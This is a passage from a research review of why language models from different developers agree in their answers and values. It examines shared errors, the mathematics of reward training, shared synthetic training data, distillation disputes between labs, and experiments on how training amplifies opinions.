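| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 | +0.02 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available | not available |
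| Gap in size wider by one standard deviation | −2.2 | not available | not available |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | +5.0 | +13.6 | +0.09 |
| Variation between pairs explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

On Hugging Face, sharing both a developer and an architecture raises two models' expected agreement from 40 to 54 percent. Two unrelated models that are both two standard deviations more accurate than average also reach 54 percent. On Helm, which includes many of the big companies' models, accuracy matters far more than a shared developer. For résumés, the effect of a shared developer is too small to distinguish from zero.

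Capable models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, although they compared each model only with other developers' models of similar accuracy. Part of the explanation may be that strong models fail mainly on trick questions and questions with faulty answer keys, while weak models' errors are more scattered. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer the wrong answers that are closest to being right. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on the hardest questions, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

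Post-training may contribute too. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. They also used their chance-corrected similarity score to compare two Falcon3 models with each other and with models from other families. Among the base models, the two Falcons were the closest pair, at 0.06, while the standard Falcon scored 0.04 with Llama and 0.02 with Mistral. Among the tuned versions, the standard Falcon scored 0.17 with Llama and 0.16 with Mistral, but 0.11 with the other Falcon. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data.

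This comparison is small, and the score depends partly on how confident the models are. Suppose two models always choose the same option on two-option questions and are right half the time. If both assign 90 percent probability to their choices, they score 0.64. If both assign 60 percent, they score 0.04, even though their choices are the same. Post-training could therefore raise the score just by making models more confident. Greater confidence would not as easily explain why Llama and Mistral overtook the other Falcon.

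### How much a shared developer adds

The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same developer generally agree more than models from different developers. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) is the most relevant test because it concerns values, although it measures which values a model generalizes from examples of preferences, not which values the model endorses. Models from the same developer gave the same answer 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for models from different developers.

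A simple test of that difference gives p < 0.001. But each model appears in many pairs, so one unusual model can affect many comparisons. An analysis that allowed for this put the developer effect at 3.6 points (95 percent interval 0.4 to 6.8, p = 0.04). Kim and colleagues' regression has the same problem because each Hugging Face model appears in 348 pairs. Its standard errors, mostly a fraction of a percentage point, are probably too small.

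Other studies find little or no developer effect:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, and those of Gemini models with one another at 0.40. Leading models and smaller open ones had a correlation of only 0.07.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Errors of different models correlated at 0.59, and models from one family were not measurably closer than others.
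- *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) had models pick out a fifth of the sentences in a document. Across 153 pairs, the median agreement beyond chance was about twice the human level. Pairs from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country, which is hard to reconcile with a strong national influence.

The effect of sharing a developer may also depend on the developer, which a single average would hide. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the wording of models' explanations of statistics. Anthropic's three models formed a tight group, but OpenAI's models were no more similar to one another than to Anthropic's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found the same contrast in how models reasoned while playing games. It used a score that is positive when a model is closer to its own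 developer's group than to any other. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while OpenAI's ranged from −0.54 to −0.68.

### Does similar writing predict similar mistakes?

Company names are a crude guide to how alike two models are, so Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better one in the models' writing. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. They then compared the answers with a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting its repeated patterns. If $L_{\text{joint}}$ is the compressed length of two texts joined together, and $L_{\text{short}}$ and $L_{\text{long}}$ are the smaller and larger of their separate compressed lengths, their distance is

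$$d=\frac{L_{\text{joint}}-L_{\text{short}}}{L_{\text{long}}}$$

For example, if each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the joined text to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. If the texts share fewer patterns and the joined text compresses to 1,950 bytes, the distance is 0.95. This distance also depends on which characters the models use, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer and measured the distance again. They kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts did not predict. This part reflects the order of the characters.

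For shared failure, they used ten other benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, and asked each model every question five times. They took all the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong, and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. The rate to expect by chance is

$$E=\frac{e_1e_2}{1-(1-e_1)(1-e_2)}\times w$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two models' error rates, so the fraction is the chance that both are wrong when at least one is. The factor $w$ is how often wrong answers from the other 36 models match on the same question. This accounts for tempting wrong options much better than assuming that models pick wrong answers at random. If both models are wrong 40 percent of the time and $w$ is one half, the expected rate is 12.5 percent. An observed rate of 25 percent then gives a corrected score of $(0.25-0.125)/(1-0.125)\approx 0.14$.

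Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer failures. The rank correlation between distance in writing and shared failure averaged −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, with a 95 percent interval from −0.31 to −0.12, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The corrected score fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. The pattern is consistent but weak, since a correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the adjusted ranks. It also depends on the shuffling step, because without that step greater distance went with slightly more shared failure.

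The score still mixes missing the same questions with giving the same wrong answers. The formula assumes that two models' errors are independent, so a benchmark with some very hard questions will raise the score even if the models' wrong answers match no more often than those of other models. Tieman and Markou also did not control for developer or base model. The compressor's results may partly reflect these shared origins, which could give models both similar writing habits and the same gaps in knowledge.

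Similarity of meaning, measured with embeddings, hardly predicted shared failure. The corrected score was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the most distant. Embeddings measure shared ideas imprecisely, but this result is a reason to be cautious about using exam errors to explain values. Whatever makes two models choose the same wrong answer in physics may have little to do with what makes them give the same advice.

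### Correlated opinions

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, compared opinions directly. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", with a few harmless ones like "cats" and "dogs". Each time, a model saw a list of the positions that other AI agents supported and had to choose one itself. To separate the model's own leaning from its tendency to follow the crowd, the researchers fitted the curve

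$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right)$$

$P$ is the probability that the model chooses the first position, and $m$ is the share of other agents who support that position minus the share who support the second. $\beta$ measures conformity, and $h$ measures the model's leaning toward the first position. If $h$ is 0.4, the model is equally likely to choose either position when 70 percent of the other agents support the second.

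De Marzo and colleagues then correlated $h$ for every pair of models. Most correlations were positive, and they tended to be stronger within a family, for example between the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 or among the Qwen models. The researchers find the general agreement unsurprising because all the models learned from overlapping text and their developers had similar aims in post-training.

These correlations are not centred, so they include any opinion that nearly every model shares. For example, the pair "climate change believer" and "climate change skeptic" will raise the correlation between almost any two models. The list also has three pairs about abortion and three about guns, so it covers fewer than 100 separate issues. The stronger resemblance within families is more informative, because a consensus among all the models should raise every correlation. But the models in each family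 share a developer rather than a checkpoint.

### Why family resemblance does not identify the cause

Suppose that sharing a base model or its pretraining data adds $a$ points to two models' agreement, and sharing post-training adds $b$. Two models from the same family usually share both, so they agree $a+b$ points more than two models from different families, which share neither. If that difference is 10 points, the base could account for all of it or none of it, and adding more pairs of the same kinds won't separate $a$ from $b$.

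Siblings with different post-training would isolate $a$, and models with different bases but the same post-training would isolate $b$. Both kinds of pair exist, because anyone can fine-tune an open model and publish the result. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chat model are siblings from different organizations. For different bases, one fine-tuner has released Gutenberg-Doppel models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

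All of these are among Kim and colleagues' 349 Hugging Face models. Their regression estimates separate effects for sharing an architecture (7.6 points) and sharing a developer (6.6 points), but two models with the same architecture don't necessarily share a base. "Architecture" in their data is only the network type listed in a model's files. The Llama type includes Falcon3 and a DeepSeek model, which have different bases, while fine-tunes of Microsoft's Phi-3 medium appear under both the Phi-3 and Mistral types. The 7.6 points could therefore be well below the effect of a shared base. "Same developer" is also a poor measure of shared post-training, since one person may publish several models made with quite different data.

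Better labels would help, but records of model ancestry are incomplete. On Helm, a model from the company Writer and one from Google gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Researchers can partly reconstruct ancestry from models' outputs. *PhyloLM* (2024) recovered known families and fine-tuning relationships this way, and *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found undocumented relationships among 305 models.

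A few studies have compared models in ways that help separate the effects of the base model and post-training. *ConSCompF* (2025) found that Mistral and OpenHermes 2.5, an outside fine-tune of it, gave similar outputs, but this is a single pair. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) grouped leaderboard models by their patterns of test answers, and models with the same reported base tended to be close together. Versions of one small Qwen model that shared a training strategy were also close, so both the base model and post-training seem to affect test answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared the variety of answers from Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on different bases.

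None of these studies used the pairs to compare values. A study that did would have trouble separating the effects of the base model from those of post-training, because many published fine-tunes start from a company's finished chat model and inherit both. For example, two models built on Meta's chat model might agree about immigration because of the raters Meta hired, even if their developers never used Meta's preference data. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from the base models and doing the post-training themselves, as in cross-tuning experiments.

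## How shared rewards could make different base models agree

Comparing released models can't separate the effects of the base model from those of post-training, but we can use the mathematics of preference training to work out what to look for. In an idealized version of that training, a shared reward can make two models with opposite leanings give the same answer most of the time, even though the difference between them remains. A trace of the base model in the finished chat model therefore doesn't rule out shared rewards as the cause of agreement.

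### The ideal result of reward training

RLHF favours answers that score well and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the model as it was when this stage began. For a given prompt $x$, the training looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

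Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the new model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability of the same answer, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the new model's answers. The second average is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models match exactly and large when the new model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

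The best possible probabilities have a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to derive DPO:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one answer's reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, its probability relative to that other answer becomes about 2.7 times what it was. If the difference is $3\beta$, the increase is about 20 times. The formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

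To see where the formula comes from, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. The derivative of the objective gives its worth on answer $y$ as $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta$. Setting this equal to one constant for all answers and rearranging gives

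$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+c$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to the prompt.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. Two people who start with different opinions and then see the same strong evidence will usually come to agree, though one will be more certain than the other.

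### Two base models, one reward

Subtracting the last equation for one answer from the same equation for another removes $c$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the result to work out when a trained model will still give varied answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

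The left side is the trained model's log-odds of answer 1 against answer 2. Suppose two developers train base models A and B directly with the same reward and the same $\beta$. The reward term is then equal for both models, so it cancels when we subtract B's log-odds from A's. The gap in log-odds between the trained models therefore equals the gap between the base models.

For example, base A might favour answer 1 by 4:1, while base B favours answer 2 by 4:1. If the reward for answer 1 is $3\beta$ higher than for answer 2, training multiplies both models' odds on answer 1 by about 20. A's odds rise from 4:1 to 80:1, and B's rise from 1:4 to 5:1. The table shows how the odds change with the strength of the reward.

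| Reward advantage of answer 1 | A gives answer 1 | B gives answer 1 | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| $1\beta$ | 92% | 40% | 42% |
| $3\beta$ | 99% | 83% | 83% |
| $5\beta$ | 99.8% | 97% | 97% |

In every row, A's odds on answer 1 are 16 times B's, but whether a researcher notices this depends on the measure. At $3\beta$, both models have the same most common answer, and the gap between their average stances has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 15. Their log-probabilities still show the whole original difference.

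The table also shows that a shared reward creates agreement only where it favors one answer by enough. B keeps its usual answer until the advantage passes $1.4\beta$, and when the two answers score equally, neither model changes. For example, most chat models compare time to a river. If reward models scored rivers and thieves equally as metaphors, ideal training would leave the reference model's ratio between them unchanged, so the preference for rivers would have to come from an earlier stage of training.

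### When raters prefer the familiar

Raters may not score equally good answers equally, though. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour conventional answers, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under the base model, which they use as the reference, and split the reward into two parts:

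$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The first part is the answer's real merit, and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When answers are equally good, training raises the base model's probability for each one to the power $\gamma$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since $\gamma$ is greater than 1, this shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one every time, about a coffee that "got mugged".

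To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The answer that was more typical, according to the base versions of Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, tended to get the higher helpfulness score. As an answer's typicality relative to the other answer rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of getting the higher score rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. In another test, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs. GPT-4 had rated the answers in one of these datasets, so the pattern is not limited to human raters.

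The evidence that raters favor more predictable answers is fairly good, but some of that preference may reflect quality. A clear, well-organized answer is easier to predict than a muddled one, and raters have good reason to find it more helpful even when both are correct. The size of the effect on a trained model is much less certain. The estimates of $\alpha$, 0.57 and 0.65, apply to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 per token is equivalent to about 0.003 for the whole answer, which would give a power of about 1.06 if $\beta$ is 0.05 and about 3.9 if $\beta$ is 0.001.

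Whatever the cause, finished models can narrow to an extremely small range of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were supposed to choose evenly among options, more than 94 percent of calls produced the same one. But models can still give rarer answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking for several jokes at once instead of one raised the average diversity score from 30 to 59 percent, and also asking for their probabilities raised it to 63 percent.

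### Sharpening can also drive models apart

Even if one model always tells the same joke, another model may tell a different one. Suppose three base models choose among three equally good answers, and typicality bias raises each model's answer probabilities to the power 3, which requires $\alpha=2\beta$.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 |
| D | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.35, 0.13 |
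| E | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.17, 0.78, 0.05 |

This kind of sharpening creates agreement only where the base models already have the same most likely answer. The first answer is the most likely one for both C and D, and their chance of agreeing rises from 36 to 47 percent. C and E have different most likely answers, and their chance of agreeing falls from 34 to 27 percent. As the power becomes very large, the chance of agreement approaches 100 percent for C and D and zero for C and E.

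*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that Gemma overuses the character name Elara, while other models overuse Elias. Such preferences can come from post-training. The paper cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced stories about an Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 examples in one open model's post-training data.

The calculation for C and E assumes that each model's raters find its more probable answers more typical. But if two developers use the same raters, those raters judge both models' answers by the same sense of what is familiar. If that sense matches C's probabilities, the bias also pulls E towards the first answer, raising that answer's probability from 30 to 59 percent, and the chance that C and E agree rises from 34 to 52 percent. The raters' preference for familiar text then acts as a shared reward and can overcome a difference between the base models.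 The HelpSteer result doesn't show which case is more common, because Llama and GLM could agree on how conventional a whole answer sounds and still favor different answers to a particular question.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The reference model is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, as in Rafailov and colleagues' description of RLHF. Reward training therefore preserves the gap between the fine-tuned models, which may be smaller than the gap between their bases if the developers used similar example answers. Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave them less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset.

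Developers also train in many rounds, and Lambert notes that the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. If each round starts from the ideal result of the last and uses the same reward, the effects add up, so three rounds with an advantage of $1\beta$ have the same result as one round with $3\beta$. A mild preference could therefore produce near-unanimity over several rounds, even if each round keeps the model fairly close to its starting point.

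The strength of the penalty matters even more. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta$ at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$. A and B would still differ by a factor of 16, but nobody could detect that difference by asking them questions. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the ideal model gives only the highest-scoring answer. If a single answer scores highest, every base would give it.

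Most RLHF still uses the penalty for moving away from the starting model, according to Lambert, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, including those of Magistral and Skywork OR-1. Their longest training runs mainly reward correct answers, so it is unclear how dropping the penalty affects a model's opinions. Real training also stops short of the ideal result. Lambert describes experiments in which reinforcement learning tended to find high-scoring solutions close to the starting model, which would help traces of the base model survive even without a penalty.

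Weak penalties don't guarantee that models will agree when several answers are about equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only resists this. Two models trained with the same reward could settle on different answers, because each gets most of its reward from the answer it already gives most often.

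Different companies use different rewards. If A's developer favours answer 1 by $3\beta$ and B's developer favours it by only $1\beta$, A will give it 99 percent of the time and B 40 percent. Such differences are likely because human ratings are noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which raters agreed with one another on 68 and 72 percent of comparisons. A developer that builds its reward model on the same base as its chat model might also reinforce that base's leanings, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep traces of the base models they are built on.

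The formula also doesn't show whether real rewards favor particular answers to questions of value. Raters who mostly judge helpfulness might have no consistent preference among answers about immigration, or they might prefer a cautious, balanced tone, which would move every model's answers in the same direction. Researchers can only find out by measuring actual reward models and trained models.

### What each account predicts

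For models that share a base, the formula predicts that the outcome of a cross-tuning experiment depends on the strength of the rewards. Suppose researchers train A and B once with a reward that favours answer 1 and once with an equally strong reward that favours answer 2. The table shows how often each resulting model gives answer 1.

| Reward | Base A | Base B |
|---|---|---|
| Favours answer 1 by $1\beta$ | 92% | 40% |
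| Favours answer 2 by $1\beta$ | 60% | 8% |
| Favours answer 1 by $3\beta$ | 99% | 83% |
| Favours answer 2 by $3\beta$ | 17% | 1% |

With the weak rewards, two models from the same base differ by 32 percentage points, and two with the same reward differ by 51. With the strong rewards, models from the same base differ by 82 points, and those with the same reward differ by 15. Within one experiment, models that share a base could therefore be more alike than models that share a reward on some questions, but not on others. This is most likely where the bases differ sharply and the preference data is nearly neutral.

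Shared rewards and shared pretraining text are rival explanations for agreement between model families. They make different predictions about how the chat models relate to their base models.

| | If shared rewards cause the agreement | If shared pretraining causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Base models of different families | Often have different favourite answers | Mostly have the same favourites already |
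| Questions on which the bases differ | Chat models converge on the answer with the higher reward | Chat models stay apart or move further apart |
| Questions on which rewards are neutral | Chat models agree little more than their bases did | Chat models agree because their bases do |
| Answers the chat models agree on | Can be ones that all the bases rarely gave | Are ones that the bases already favoured |

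A rise in agreement during post-training fits both explanations, because sharpening also makes models agree more wherever their bases share a favourite, as with C and D. Questions on which the bases have different favourites distinguish the explanations better, because a shared reward should bring the models' answers closer together, whereas sharpening each base's own preferences should push them further apart.

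## Shared training data: who learns from whose answers, and whether opinions come along

A shared reward can make different base models agree, but only if developers train on similar preferences. We can partly check this for open models, because their developers often list the datasets they used. Many of these datasets were built from the output of the same few chat models, most of them OpenAI's.

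### Where the public datasets come from

Stanford researchers released Alpaca, one of the first popular instruction datasets, in March 2023. They started from 175 human-written tasks and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 new instructions with answers. They then trained Meta's Llama base model to act as an assistant by imitating OpenAI's answers. Vicuna, another early open chat model, learned from about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT.

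| Dataset | Source of the requests | Source of the answers or ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | An OpenAI model, building on 175 human examples | The same OpenAI model |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT |
| WildChat | Users of a free public chatbot | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| UltraFeedback | Older instruction datasets | 17 models wrote the answers, GPT-4 rated them |
| Tülu 3 | Public datasets and model-written prompts | Many models, including GPT-4o, which also rated the preference pairs |
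| Skywork's reward model data (2024) | Mostly Llama chat models | Mostly Llama chat models, with automatic and some human ratings |

OpenAI's models wrote or rated answers in five of the six datasets. The datasets also overlap, since Tülu 3 includes conversations from WildChat. A developer that combines several of them for variety may still be training its model mostly on the output of one company's models.

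UltraFeedback could make models agree in a different way from Alpaca. It has four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored them all. A model trained on these scores learns to give the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly, without having to copy GPT-4's wording. Skywork's data can influence models even more indirectly, because other developers can download the reward models Skywork trained on it and use them to train chat models without opening the dataset.

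Ceron and colleagues found that only a small part of post-training data is openly political. But requests for advice about work or family also bring out a model's priorities. The choice of dataset affects a model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on WildChat or Alpaca changes the stances a base model takes.

### What developers disclose

Microsoft reported in December 2024 that synthetic text made up most of the training data for Phi-4, and that its earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama bases, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. But most disclosed distillation happens inside one company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

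Some models have also called themselves by a competitor's name. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request because it would break OpenAI's policies. An xAI engineer said the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and the company had accidentally picked some up. A year later, the newly released DeepSeek-V3 often called itself ChatGPT. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately put synthetic data into pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

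These slips are weak evidence about values. A model can pick up the wrong name from a modest number of web pages without taking on the other model's opinions. A developer can also correct only the name, so a model that names itself correctly may have copied just as much. But DeepSeek's account makes it harder to separate shared post-training from shared base models as explanations, because answers from one company's chat models had reached another company's base model through ordinary pretraining.

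Anthropic released an early set of human preference comparisons in 2022, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the comparisons they use to train their current models. Outsiders don't know how many of the ratings come from people and how many from other models, how many concern politics or ethics, or whether the companies hire the same contractors to do the rating. They therefore can't check directly whether GPT, Claude and Gemini learned from similar preferences.

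### Accusations between companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions by generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June.

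The US government then made similar accusations. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, US agencies named six Chinese companies. That month, Anthropic also claimed that some Chinese labs had passed their customers' prompts to Claude and presented its answers as their own (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*).

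The Chinese government has rejected the charges. In July it insisted that the country's AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In September its commerce ministry said that the American officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). Alibaba did not respond to questions from Chen and Zhang. Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the charges an attempt to hold back competitors and distillation a widely used technique. Independent researchers have also objected, pointing to a lack of evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude, and some highlight Kimi K3's own technical innovations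 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

If the numbers are right, 29 million exchanges would be enough for many datasets the size of the one Tülu 3's developers used for supervised fine-tuning, which had about a million examples. But Anthropic describes the aim as extracting capabilities, and a long programming session might add hundreds of exchanges without one question about values. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* also notes that the disclosures don't measure how widespread distillation is in China.

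The dates are also a problem for this explanation of shared values. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba began in April 2026. Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 more than a year earlier, and that model already had almost the same value profile as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The 2026 campaign therefore could not have contributed to that similarity, though earlier copying could have.

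### Training on a known mixture of opinions

To test whether opinions in training data reach the model, researchers need to know which opinions the data contains. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built such data from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They compared two groups at a time, such as Democrats and Republicans, and kept only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differed, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained models on 25 rewordings of each "covered" question and held back the "uncovered" ones. They then tested the models on the uncovered questions and on the covered questions in their original wording.

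For each pair of groups, the researchers made eleven datasets, in which group 1's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on these datasets in five ways, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers a question several times and training favors the answers that score above the batch's average. Every stage before the last used balanced data.

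If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives group 1's and group 2's majority answer, its agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

A model that takes each side equally often scores 0.5. On the covered questions, all three base models generally became more one-sided than their data. The table shows ten of the Llama models trained on the party questions.

| Training path | Democratic share of final data | Agreement with Democrats | Democratic share of final data | Agreement with Democrats |
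|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 40% | 26% | 60% | 72% |
| SFT, DPO | 40% | 24% | 60% | 75% |
| SFT, GRPO | 40% | 24% | 60% | 70% |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 40% | 25% | 60% | 77% |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 30% | 22% | 80% | 74% |

Looking only at a model's most likely answer would show some amplification even if the model had learned the proportions perfectly, because an answer with a probability of 60 percent would count as its answer every time. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the full probabilities. Amplification was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

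The training path affected amplification more than the base model did. Paths ending in GRPO amplified least, especially when DPO came first. When 80 percent of the answers in the data were Democratic, the model trained with DPO and then GRPO was slightly less one-sided than its data. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that it gives nearly the same answer every time, which leaves GRPO with few differences to reward.

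Because of amplification, developers don't need identical data to produce similar models. On the education questions, a Llama model trained with DPO on a 70:30 mixture gave the larger side's answer 97 percent of the time. If two such models departed from that answer independently, they would still match on about 94 percent of the questions, compared with 58 percent if both followed the 70:30 proportions. A mild tilt shared by several companies' datasets could therefore lead their models to agree almost all the time. The effect was weaker on questions the training data didn't cover, where scores moved in the direction of the data but leveled off once the mixture was more lopsided than about 70:30.

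A later stage of training doesn't always erase an earlier lean. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second round of SFT on balanced data brought one-sided Llama models back to the middle, but DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started. The idealized formula for reward training predicts this, because two answers that earn the same reward keep their old relative odds. So if several developers begin with SFT data from one teacher, preference data with no consistent opinion won't undo the resemblance between their models.

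However, the models may have learned a habit of choosing high numbers rather than a set of opinions. Survey options usually run in order, for instance from strong agreement to strong disagreement, so such a habit can look like a political position. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the effect of the data usually reversed too, whereas a model that had learned what Democrats think should have chosen the same answers in either order. Replacing the numbers with letters also shrank the effect, sharply on some of the longer paths.

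The experiment also doesn't show how far training moved the base models from their original opinions, because before SFT they chose the first option on at least 95 percent of questions, whatever it was. The datasets were also far more concentrated on opinion questions than real ones are. The pattern held when the researchers added five general questions for every opinion question, but opinions still made up 17 percent of the data, several times the share of political content that Ceron and colleagues found in real post-training datasets.

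### From a Llama teacher to Qwen and OLMo students

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a model can pick up a preference from data that doesn't mention it. For each pair of groups and each training path, they chose two Llama 3.1 8B models with opposite leanings as teachers. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests that don't involve opinions: WinoGrande (which noun a pronoun refers to), MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Three smaller base models learned to reproduce the answers, each of which was a single number or letter for WinoGrande and MMLU.

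The researchers measured transfer as the gap between the agreement scores of students with opposite teachers. If the preference didn't transfer, the gap should be about zero.

| Model | Gap on covered questions (points) | Gap on uncovered questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the teachers) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
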